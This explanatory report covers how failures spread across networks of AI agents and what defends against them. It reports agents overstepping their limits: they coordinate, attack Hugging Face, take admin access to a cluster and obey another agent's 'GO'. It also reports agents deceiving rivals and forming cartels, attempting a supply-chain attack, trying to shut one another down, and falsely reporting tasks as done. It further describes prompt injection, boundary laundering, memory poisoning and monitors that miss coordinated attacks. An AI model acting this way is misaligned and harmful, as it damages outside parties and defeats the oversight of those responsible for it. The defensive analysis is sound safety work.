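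Wang and Saxena gave three current language models shares in one company and showed them a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models did the same when they read the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decided as the models had. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold all its shares in one order and the orders arrived at about the same time.

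Another simulation involved no false news and no attacker. It began with a 9.2% fall in prices, about the size of the 2010 crash. With 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall, the drop grew to 17.3%. The formula for a spreading fault, 1/(1−R), gives a rough idea of the feedback. If each 1% fall led to enough selling to cause a further 0.47% fall, R would be 0.47 and the original drop would grow by a factor of about 1.9, as it did here. If twice as many such agents had twice the effect, R would be close to 1, and the formula would put almost no limit on the fall.

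Selling on bad news or in a falling market is a reasonable choice for one investor, and human investors sold Emulex too. The danger is that many agents make the same choice at once. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters provided only as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters would have. US exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply, but that pause didn't start in any of the 300 simulated runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and loss limits that worked outside the model prevented both the headline crashes and the deepening of the 2010-sized crash.

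How often this could happen in a real market depends on what share of the trading in a company's stock comes from similar agents. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, but that total doesn't show how many hold the same stock. Four hundred agents selling together would probably matter a great deal to a small company but little to one of the largest.

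### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents worked together, although the company had meant each to work alone. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

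The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a service that all the agents used to install software. Within hours, more than 50 others had joined the exchange, and by the end of 13 July the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work among themselves. METR estimates that one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their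 own task by running experiments to find out something useful to the others.

Much of this effort came from a shared mistake. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But they had read that the test also checked how an agent obtained its flag, and they warned each other that a flag alone would not be enough. This was true of the published test but not of OpenAI's version, which would have accepted the flags they already had. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

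The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and some copied private test data to a public page. The agents also harmed OpenAI. Heavy use by its agents had already knocked out the software service on 4 July, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI delayed important training runs and still had its largest one on hold in late August. It says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

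People had chances to stop it earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. One team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

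### How much the agents influenced one another

Some agents took another agent's word as permission. In one case, an agent stopped because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same messages, called the attack unethical and left. OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

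We can't tell from such exchanges how many agents would have misbehaved anyway. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that took part were at most about 6% of the total, and they were probably not typical. They may already have had a motive to cheat, and the messages may mainly have given them an excuse.

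There is better evidence that the group made its members more capable. METR found that the agents together reached some milestones that they could not have reached alone. But Anderson also describes an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Coordination may help more in an attack, where one agent's discovery can make another's next step possible, than in a search that agents can divide up in advance.

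The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring and used models with a reduced tendency to refuse cyberattacks. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that the safeguards on the company's commercial products would have detected the activity. Both findings come from OpenAI's own tests, which it ran after it knew what to look for. Even so, the number of agents that joined the attack is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would do the same.

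The outside investigation was also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. The agents had falsified passages, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in at OpenAI's own cluster.

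### Unplanned cooperation and conflict at Anthropic

Models from another developer have also cooperated when they were supposed to work separately. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute announced on 4 August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack during a security test. The model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in different test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

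Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI incident, but it suggests that the behaviour is not limited to one company's models. The two companies may have encouraged it in similar ways, though. OpenAI believes its agents learned to seek each other out because it had trained some of them to work in teams, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training.

Agents can also work against one another when nobody intends them to. Anthropic tested three agents that had to rewrite the same program in different languages. Each instruction was ordinary, but together they conflicted. Anderson adds that the agents tried to shut one another down before escalating to self-copying malware. A company could accidentally create a milder conflict if one department told its agent to fill every appointment and another told its agent to keep some free for emergencies.

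Training that protects a single agent from being cheated can make a group worse if the agent protects itself by cheating others. Anthropic trained Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude then lied to others, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

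### Testing agents together

Most safety tests still examine one agent at a time. Anderson found only two exceptions in developers' published safety reports: Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5. Single-agent tests remain useful, because an agent that leaks passwords alone will probably leak them in a group. Testing one agent on an impossible task might also have shown that OpenAI's models rarely gave up, but it could not have shown what hundreds of them would do once they could pool their work.

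Yang and colleagues recommend testing whether a failure depends on interaction by comparing the same system with and without the link between its agents. If the failure is equally common without the link, it comes from the individual agents. If it becomes rarer, interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears, interaction was creating it. For the OpenAI incident, this would mean running the same agents on the same tasks with no way to exchange messages, then counting how many still attacked an outside company. The comparison doesn't work for failures such as price-fixing, which an agent can't commit alone. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works on evaluation and concluded that isolating the effect of interaction remains an open problem.

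Group tests also need to be large. Suppose one agent in 1,000 will leave a message for others when it gets stuck. A test with 50 agents has about a 5% chance of including such an agent, whereas a deployment of 20,000 would include about 20. One may be enough to start a message board that hundreds of others join. Tests must also cover different combinations of agents, and even the seven in the clinic example form 120 groups of two or more.

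For groups, Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents and what share of agents adopts a risky behaviour. They present these measures as a framework to test later, so it isn't known whether a good score would predict safe operation.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to begin with simulations and increase agents' exposure to real consequences in stages. Their advice assumes that one organisation controls all the agents. The clinic could run simulations with copies of its own booking agent, but it would need six other owners to cooperate to include theirs. Any of those owners could replace its model a week after the test, leaving the clinic connected to a group of agents that nobody had tested together.

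## Limiting how far a failure can travel

The clinic can't test its booking agent with every version of its partners' agents, so it also needs controls that limit the harm when one of those agents fails. A control can reduce the number of systems a fault reaches, the chance that the fault crosses each connection, or the damage it does in each system it reaches.

Suppose every agent in the network has six contacts, as the booking agent does, and a fault has a 15% chance of crossing to each. The reproduction number, R, is then 0.9, and a fault brings down ten systems on average. With three contacts each, R falls to 0.45 and the total to about 1.8. The table adds an invented cost of $1,000 per failed system:

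| Change | R | Expected total of failed systems | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Three contacts instead of six | 0.45 | 1.8 | $1,800 |
| Three contacts and half the chance of crossing | 0.225 | 1.3 | $1,300 |
| Three contacts and half the damage per system | 0.45 | 1.8 | $900 |

Here it is better to halve the contacts first and the damage second, because in this model halving R saves more than halving the damage only while R is above two-thirds. Having fewer contacts would also have done little to stop the clinic's wrong date, which crossed nearly every connection it reached. With three contacts, R is still 3 if an error is certain to cross each connection.

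ASI08, the entry on cascading failures in OWASP's list, covers how a fault spreads and grows, whatever started it. Other entries cover the original faults, such as poisoned memory. ASI08's advice includes isolating agents, checking outputs before other agents act on them, and using quotas and circuit breakers to contain the damage.

### Removing connections

An allow list names the addresses that an agent's computer may contact, and software outside the model blocks all others. Telling the agent to stay within bounds is a much weaker safeguard. Matsuoka describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models had internet access but permission to attack only a simulated network. In two cases, a model used real accounts or services outside that network.

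A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without reaching the rest. According to Matsuoka, sandboxing broke the infection cycle of AgentWorm, the self-copying attack described earlier, whereas the most specific warning in the agents' instructions only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Yet none of the 82 public configurations in a survey had the sandbox turned on. This suggests that many users keep the default setting, which is off, though people who publish their settings may be less careful than a hospital's security team.

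Failures can also spread through shared memory. The clinic could give each patient's case its own memory, delete it after the appointment, and stop the agent from editing its own startup instructions. In the earlier example of an infected assistant, deleting memories within a day was enough to stop the spread. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing up memory and privileges may be a more durable defence than general text filtering.

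Access to tools needs similar separation. The agent that reads strangers' e-mails could have no tools and pass on only a name, a date and a code for the type of visit. A date field can't hold a paragraph of instructions, though the date in it could still be wrong.

Splitting one agent into several also adds connections. In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing groups of agents, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful web-browsing requests to the model Qwen3-235B. The requests succeeded 17% of the time when the model worked alone and 36% when a coordinator divided the work among several agents. A clinic that splits its booking agent for safety should therefore retest the whole system.

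Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's agents got out of their test network through a previously unknown flaw in a program that let them install software. Even a single permitted connection needs the same maintenance as any other entry point.

### Checking the sender and the message

A forger can imitate the insurer's wording but not its digital signature. The insurer's agent signs each message with a private key, and the booking agent checks the signature against the message using the matching public key, which the insurer publishes. If someone changes even one character of the date on the way, this check fails. The booking agent then checks that the message is recent and that the insurer has not cancelled the key.

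Like a signed agent card, a signed message can still contain an unintentional error. Ordinary software with no AI could have compared the date on the approval with the date on the request and held the booking when they differed. This check would have caught the wrong date and brought the chance of the error crossing close to zero.

After identifying the sender, the booking agent must check what that sender is allowed to request. A signature doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because the transport firm's agent can sign a request that began with a stranger. Yang and colleagues describe proposals such as Agentic JWT, which ties a permission to the user's original purpose so that later agents can check it. Such schemes work only if every handoff preserves that information. Other agents may also keep what they received through a permission after it is cancelled.

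The clinic's network has seven owners, so no organisation is the obvious one to keep the list of identities. One proposal, BlockA2A, uses identities that no central authority controls and a shared record of actions that is hard to alter. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that this lets participants hold agents of different kinds to account and withdraw their access. All seven owners would still have to join the scheme.

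### Separating instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system built on the assumption that a model may obey instructions planted in text it reads. CaMeL therefore prevents the model that reads untrusted text from choosing any actions.

Suppose a receptionist tells the booking agent to read a patient's e-mail and move her appointment to the day she asks for. A planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, extracts a date, checks the diary and moves the appointment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns a date. If the e-mail also contains a request for Friday's patient list, the system doesn't send the list, because the program has no step for doing so.

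The planning model never sees the extracted date. Ordinary software stores the date with tags. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks the tags against the operator's rules. For instance, it could refuse to send a patient's address to anyone not entitled to read it.

The protection covers only what those rules specify. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which a program sends an e-mail to an address that the second model found in untrusted text. The rule requires a trusted subject and body, so planted text can't change either. But it doesn't restrict the recipient, so planted text could still redirect the message. A related defence, ROPE, covers this gap. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), it allows sensitive values only if they come from the user, a source the user has authorised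 or an authoritative record. For the clinic, that could mean using only the e-mail address in the patient's file.

CaMeL was built for one agent, and its guarantee does not extend to several. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to also send the applicants' details to an outside address.

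The first two agents followed their programs. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent takes whatever the coordinator writes to be what its user wants, so its planning model treated the planted text as an instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source, if the agents can use one result in a later request.

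Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the other carries data, which it can't access. The software rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded on average in 12.9% of attempts with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and none with multi-CaMeL. The rate without a defence varied widely between models; it was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result shouldn't be taken as immunity, since attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested.

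Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate on 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. If the clinic used models that strong and its work resembled these tasks, staff would have to finish about 140 more of every 1,000 requests themselves. Part of the drop occurs because the planner must write its program before it sees any data, so it can't revise the program when a reply contains something unexpected.

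CaMeL would not have prevented the clinic's wrong date, because the date was an error in the data, not an instruction. Multi-CaMeL would also be hard to use across the clinic's network. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which one agent directs the others, but the clinic would have to trust six other owners to keep instructions and data apart.

### Giving each agent less authority

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its current task needs. When the booking agent arranges a car, for example, the records system could issue a token that lets the agent read one address and one time, expires after ten minutes and doesn't allow changes. A thief who copied the token would learn only where one patient will be that morning.

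The records system itself has to enforce the restriction. Matsuoka points out that a list of permissions guarantees nothing if the model has to interpret it, because text that misleads the model can also mislead it about the list.

Writing such permissions by hand for every task would take too long. Progent, another defence that *Evolution Under Fire* describes, generates them from the user's request and applies them to every later use of a tool. This stops planted text from widening the agent's access, but a vague request may still produce vague permissions.

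The attack on Hugging Face shows why a second barrier is useful. OpenAI's agents created tokens with permission to change some of the company's code, then proposed a change meant to make the company's automated build system search for more credentials. Matsuoka reports that rules about what the build system could run blocked the dangerous part of the change. Hugging Face found no sign that altered models or software had reached the public.

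### Approvals and limits

Some actions are hard to undo, such as sending out a medical record, paying a stranger or stopping a medicine. For these, the agent can propose the action while ordinary software holds it for a person to review. The person sees the exact action beside the original request, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake. The software then carries out only what the person approved.

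Approvals take time, and tired people approve things without reading them. If the booking agent needs 200 approvals a day and each takes two minutes, somebody spends six hours and forty minutes on them. Reviewing only the 15 actions that can't be reversed takes half an hour. The clinic can shorten the list further by making more actions reversible, for example by holding new payments overnight or keeping deleted files for a month.

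Limits contain the damage even when nobody knows what went wrong. The clinic's bank could cap each payment at $200 and the daily total at $5,000. The daily cap has to apply to all the agents combined, unlike the separate limits on the hospital's purchasing agents.

A rate limit works with the time it takes to notice a problem:

most bad actions = allowed rate × time until somebody stops the agent

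If a faulty agent can send 20 messages an hour and staff take three hours to stop it, it can send at most 60 messages. If each goes to a different agent and has a 15% chance of passing on the fault, the agent infects nine others on average (R = 9). Lowering R to 0.9 would require a limit of two messages an hour, which would make most agents useless. Noticing the fault within 20 minutes would work almost as well, lowering R to about 1. A rate limit therefore gives staff more time to respond, but it rarely stops a spread by itself.

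### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls between two systems when errors or activity pass a set limit. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and it counts failures. Suppose the insurer's agent starts to fail, and 10 of the booking agent's last 20 calls get no answer. The breaker opens and immediately refuses every call for the next minute, so the booking agent can turn to its fallback without waiting. The breaker then enters a trial state and lets one call through. It closes again if that call succeeds and reopens for another minute if it fails.

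The breaker protects both the insurer and the booking agent. If ten patients a minute need approval and the booking agent tries each request three times, the struggling insurer receives 30 calls a minute. With the breaker open, it receives about one a minute. The booking agent also stops accumulating unanswered requests, so patients with other insurers can still book.

A breaker that counts only errors would have missed the wrong date, because the insurer's reply arrived promptly and in the correct format. Breakers for AI agents should also respond to unusual behaviour. The clinic's breaker could open when more than 5% of approvals carry a different date from the request, or when an agent sends five times its usual number of messages. Harmless surges, such as the first morning of flu vaccinations, also trip such limits.

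### Blocking every path

A single control can prevent a harm that depends on several conditions. Matsuoka explains that an agent can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret, something triggers the leak, the agent has the authority to act, a route out exists, and somebody can receive the data. Removing any one of these conditions stops the leak. But if the harm can happen in several ways, blocking one may leave the others open.

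A cut set is a group of controls that together block every path to a particular harm. It is minimal if dropping any one control would reopen a path. Matsuoka works this out for a scenario in which many agents carry a hidden instruction to delete all the files and backups they can reach. He considers three paths:

| Path | How the instruction reaches many agents | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Release | It comes with a popular model or add-on | A trigger sent to many agents |
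| Planting | Somebody writes it into shared memory or settings later | A trigger sent to many agents |
| Copying | Agents pass it to one another | The copied message or a later trigger |

Blocking triggers closes the release and planting paths but leaves the copying path open. Blocking both triggers and copying closes all three paths, and neither measure is enough alone, so the pair is a minimal cut set. Checking every release, controlling what anyone can write to memory, and blocking copying together form another. An organisation that only scans new models for hidden instructions closes only one of the three paths.

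One control can also be enough if every path depends on the condition it removes. All three paths require the instruction to be present, survive and be triggered. They also require an agent with authority to delete, important files within its reach, and a victim who can't recover in time. Removing any one of the six conditions prevents the large-scale loss, but some are easier to remove than others. Finding the instruction or its trigger means recognising harmful text, which is unreliable. Ordinary software, however, can refuse mass deletions and keep backups where no agent can reach them. Matsuoka found no public record of the whole scenario happening, but the same controls would also protect against a simple mistake.

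The clinic could do this for a smaller harm, such as the transport firm learning a patient's diagnosis. A filter on messages to the firm blocks the obvious path. But if the booking agent writes "HIV clinic" in the patient's calendar, the assistant on her phone may pass that on when it confirms the car. Withholding the diagnosis from the booking agent closes both of these paths, but not one that begins with the laboratory's agent. The clinic may not have thought of that path, and a cut set is only sure to block the paths that were listed when it was chosen.

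Controls also fail sometimes, and two similar filters may miss the same attacks, just as similar models share errors. Combining different kinds of control, such as a filter and a spending limit, is therefore safer. In the best-protected design that Matsuoka compares, software outside the model blocks each path in at least two places.

### What protection costs in tests

The loss of cooperation caused by protective measures is known as the multi-agent security tax. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured it in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. In each run, one agent received a malicious message meant to cause an explosion, and the researchers checked whether the group acted on it. They also tested whether individual agents would still accept unusual but harmless requests.

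The defences were either warnings in the agents' instructions or "vaccines", false memories of having handled an unrelated attack safely. These are averages over five OpenAI models:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
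| Memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents safer but much less helpful. The share of harmless requests that one version of GPT-4o accepted fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. If harmless requests outnumber attacks by 1,000 to one, the instruction to be wary causes about 3,300 extra refusals for every attack it stops. A clinic receives many odd but harmless requests, so the instruction would do more harm than good there unless the attacks were very serious.

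The false memories didn't measurably reduce cooperation, so improving security doesn't have to make agents less cooperative. But they didn't help every model. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion in half its runs, with or without the memory of refusing. All of these models are old, and Peigné and colleagues tested only simple attacks in one setting. They also measured cooperation by whether agents accepted strange requests, which is a rough stand-in.

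Later tests with newer models showed that a defence can work well against one threat and fail against another. In Hagag and colleagues' programming tests, a compromised agent secretly tried to insert security flaws into code. It succeeded in 72% of runs without a defence, and in 12% when a smaller model checked each action and could block it. Two agents working together succeeded in 30% of runs with or without this monitor. Each of their actions looked harmless alone, so a monitor that judged one action at a time found little to block.

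The monitor also blocked at least one legitimate action in 28% of ordinary tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. If a person had to clear each block, a clinic with 1,000 tasks a day would have at least 280 to clear. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms but let the compromised agent succeed 30% of the time. Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that acts reduced the share of problems solved by 9.2 percentage points, whether or not there was an attack.

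These results probably make the defences look more effective than they are. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks, which they say likely overstates how well static defences work. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them. A defence's success rate against older attacks is therefore a poor guide to how likely a new one is to get through. Spending caps and withheld permissions hold up better, because even an attacker who completely fools the model can't get past them without also breaking other software.

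### When a control causes the failure

A control can become something that every system depends on. Suppose the clinic's agents need a fresh token every ten minutes, and the service that issues tokens fails for 15 minutes. Every agent stops, even though none of them is faulty. With tokens that last 12 hours, most of the agents would keep running through the outage, but a thief could use a stolen token for up to 12 hours. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about central control in general. It can improve oversight, but it can also increase the harm when the controlling system fails.

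Circuit breakers can also turn a small fault into a large one. If many clinics' breakers open at once and send all their requests to one backup provider, the backup may fail under the load. Some equipment in the Virginia data centres that disconnected from the grid together in 2024 had to be reconnected by hand, like a breaker with no trial state.

A breaker is most dangerous when it cuts off something vital. Suppose the pharmacy's agent checks the clinic's records for allergies before it prepares a medicine. After several errors the breaker opens, and the agent receives no answer. If its software treats the missing answer as "no allergies", a patient may get a drug that could kill her. An attacker could cause this by sending bad requests until the breaker opens.

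The breaker's settings therefore have to depend on which error is worse. A payment can wait, so the software should stop it while the breaker is open. An allergy check should go to a pharmacist, and no one should dispense the medicine until she has answered. Waiting is also dangerous if the medicine is urgent, such as insulin, so the pharmacist needs a way to override the block, and the system should record who used it and why. Giving each caller its own breaker would prevent one customer's failed requests from cutting off everyone else.

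## Detecting a spreading failure and keeping services running

Limits and breakers give staff more time to respond to a failure, which helps only if somebody notices it. Suppose one agent holds a wrong date, and the number of agents holding it doubles every ten minutes. After half an hour eight agents have the wrong date, and after two hours, in a large enough network, 4,096 do. Staff then have to trace the fault to its source, contain it and repair the damage, while patients still need appointments.

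An agent's own report is an unreliable way to detect failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined cases in which an agent said it had finished a task but the records showed it had failed. These cases made up only 3% of failures in one group of tasks but almost half in others. Simple programs based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of them as the best AI judge did, for the same amount of human review. The date check described earlier is better still, because it doesn't depend on anything the agent says.

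### Harmless steps in a harmful order

Suppose the booking agent saves next week's patient list in a shared folder so that the receptionist can print it. While tidying up, a filing agent moves the list into a folder of supplier paperwork. That evening, an accounts agent sends everything in that folder to the transport firm, as it does every day. Together, the agents have sent the patient list to an outside company, but each did its normal job, so a filter that checked the three actions separately would have no reason to stop any of them.

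To catch a spreading failure, a monitor has to connect its steps. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that follows four channels: messages between agents, shared memory, tool use, and execution (how long each agent runs, how much text it processes and whether it reports errors).

After every turn, CASPIAN estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's, beyond what the other agent's own past predicts. For example, the accounts agent's past predicts the ten files it sends every evening, but if it sends forty after the filing agent has changed the folder, the link between the two agents gets a high score. CASPIAN scores every connected pair of agents in each channel, then combines the scores into a table with one row and one column per agent.

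Two numbers summarise the table. They are its largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence in the group. The monitor tracks the gap between them:

gap = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

When one coordinator directs the work, a single pattern dominates. For example, a λ₁ of 1.0 and a λ₂ of 0.2 give a gap of 0.8. If the agents start to drive one another, the second pattern becomes closer in strength to the first, and values of 1.2 and 0.9 give a gap of 0.25. CASPIAN enters a watch state when λ₁ and the sum of the two values are growing while the gap is shrinking. In the tests, the gap stayed wide during harmless runs and shrank by 59% to 85% during attacks, depending on the type of attack.

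Once the watch conditions hold, CASPIAN sounds the alarm immediately if influence has also shifted abruptly or spread across channels, and a strong enough route exists for it to travel along. Otherwise, CASPIAN observes for 1/gap turns (four turns at a gap of 0.25) and sounds the alarm if the watch conditions hold for at least half of those turns and influence shifts or spreads during them. Taken literally, the published formulas make the tests for an abrupt shift and a strong route pass almost every time the watch conditions hold, so CASPIAN would rarely wait. But leaving these tests out changed the results, so the software may use stricter versions.

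### How much CASPIAN catches

The test set had 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks and 169 harmless. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each one on four agent team designs, for a total of 2,908 runs. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless runs triggered an alarm, CASPIAN caught 79% of attacks overall and 74% within five turns.

The method was compared with others on AutoGen, the team design where it worked best. The other methods include Prompt Guard 2, which filters single messages; BlindGuard, which looks for unusual patterns in communication between agents; and judges, which are language models that read either one turn or the last ten.

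| Method | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Alert within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Judge, one turn | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Judge, ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| BlindGuard | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

A judge that read the complete record after each run ended caught 71.3% of attacks. Some of CASPIAN's lead comes from having more information. When Venkatesh and colleagues restricted it to messages, it caught 61% of attacks across all the tests, down from 79%.

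The two columns also measure different things. The 5% false-alarm rate is for a score given to the whole run, while the five-turn figure counts live alerts, which may have a different false-alarm rate. None of the attackers adapted to avoid this kind of monitoring. Monitoring added less than 1% to the computing time per turn, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle, because the clinic can't record what happens inside its partners' agents.

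*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor whose operator first chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 5%, then uses past examples to find the alarm threshold that should stay within it. In one experiment, a scoring model rated each step as Claude Haiku 4.5 and an older Mistral model solved mathematics problems. A single threshold kept false alarms within the limit and detected wrong answers earlier than more elaborate statistical methods. This monitor watches one model at a time, so it would miss the patient list moving between three agents. CASPIAN can detect such a sequence and needs no past examples, but it doesn't give the operator a comparable guarantee about false alarms.

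### Five thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a network carries 5 million messages a day, of which 50 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 48 real alerts and 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 53 people a full working day.

CASPIAN checks whole runs, which are far fewer than messages, but it has the same problem. Attacks made up 77% of its test runs, so with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 98% of its alerts would be correct. In a service with 100,000 runs a day, ten of them attacks, the same detector would produce eight correct alerts and 5,000 false ones each day.

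An overall accuracy score can hide differences in how many alerts detection systems raise. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well models detect employees who threaten their own company, two models got the same overall score, but one flagged three people and the other 41. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on industrial control from CISA, ASD's ACSC and other agencies across seven countries, tells operators to compare expected false alarms with the number of real events.

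A second check can make the workload manageable. Suppose software holds each flagged message for a few seconds while another method examines it, keeping 90% of the real alerts and clearing 99% of the false ones. That leaves 43 real alerts and 50 false ones, which one person can review in a day. This assumes the two methods make mistakes independently, so a second language model reading the same text would probably clear fewer false alerts.

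### Finding the source and cutting it off

When CASPIAN raises an alert, it also names the likely origin of the fault, the agent that amplified it most, and the "bridge" agent that relayed it to the rest of the group. Depending on the test and team design, it identified the origin correctly in 73% to 86% of successful cascades, and all three agents in 33% to 51%. This is accurate enough to help staff decide where to look first, but too unreliable to justify cutting off only the named agent and assuming that the rest are healthy.

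The clinic could make tracing easier by giving each booking a case number and attaching it to every resulting message and record. A search for that number would have shown that the wrong date went to the laboratory, the pharmacy and the transport firm. The clinic could follow the date further only if the other owners kept the number in their own records.

Quarantine cuts an agent's connections but keeps its memory and logs. This is usually better than deleting or rebuilding the agent, because investigators need the evidence. The clinic should also hold back recent messages from the agent that others have not yet acted on. If the source of the failure is uncertain, the clinic can stop payments and changes to medicines across the whole group while still letting agents read the diary.

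Quarantine doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's token. The records system has to reject that token, along with any refresh token and any passes the agent obtained for others. Staff should issue new credentials only after cleaning the agent, since otherwise the attacker may collect the new ones. They also need to know what else uses the old credential. If the pharmacy's allergy check shares a key with the booking agent, cancelling the key stops both, so each agent should have its own.

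### Why poisoned memory is hard to clean

Rollback returns a system to a copy saved before the failure. It works well for a program whose latest update was faulty. Rolling back a memory that agents have been using is harder, because later work may depend on a bad entry in it.

Suppose somebody plants a note on Monday saying that one surgeon's patients don't need blood tests. By Friday the agents have arranged 40 procedures without tests and written the rule into a weekly summary, and the laboratory has given the free slots to other people. Deleting the note doesn't undo any of this. Restoring Monday's backup, made before the note was planted, removes the note and the summary, but it also removes a week of genuine bookings and still leaves the 40 patients without tests.

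*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where parts of a deleted memory entry can survive, including summaries, search indexes, shared stores and lessons an agent has drawn from experience. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems, and poisoned content spread beyond the original entries in all five.

*MemPoison* (2026) had a more encouraging result: more than 90% of the poisoned answers returned to normal after the researchers deleted the poisoned entry and ran the agent again. But the researchers knew which entry to delete, which an operator often doesn't, and they measured only new answers. Decisions an agent has already made, such as the 40 bookings, would still need correcting.

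Deleting a poisoned entry can also destroy useful facts. A note might record a patient's penicillin allergy but also contain an instruction to send her records to a certain address. In a test with 30 poisoned entries, *memorywire* (2026), which describes a format for storing agents' memories, found that no automatic method could remove instructions mixed with true facts without destroying useful memories. Its recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. For the other kinds of poison, recording each entry's source and rolling back to an earlier state worked better than looking for suspicious content. The format's developers also designed the test, so the results need independent confirmation.

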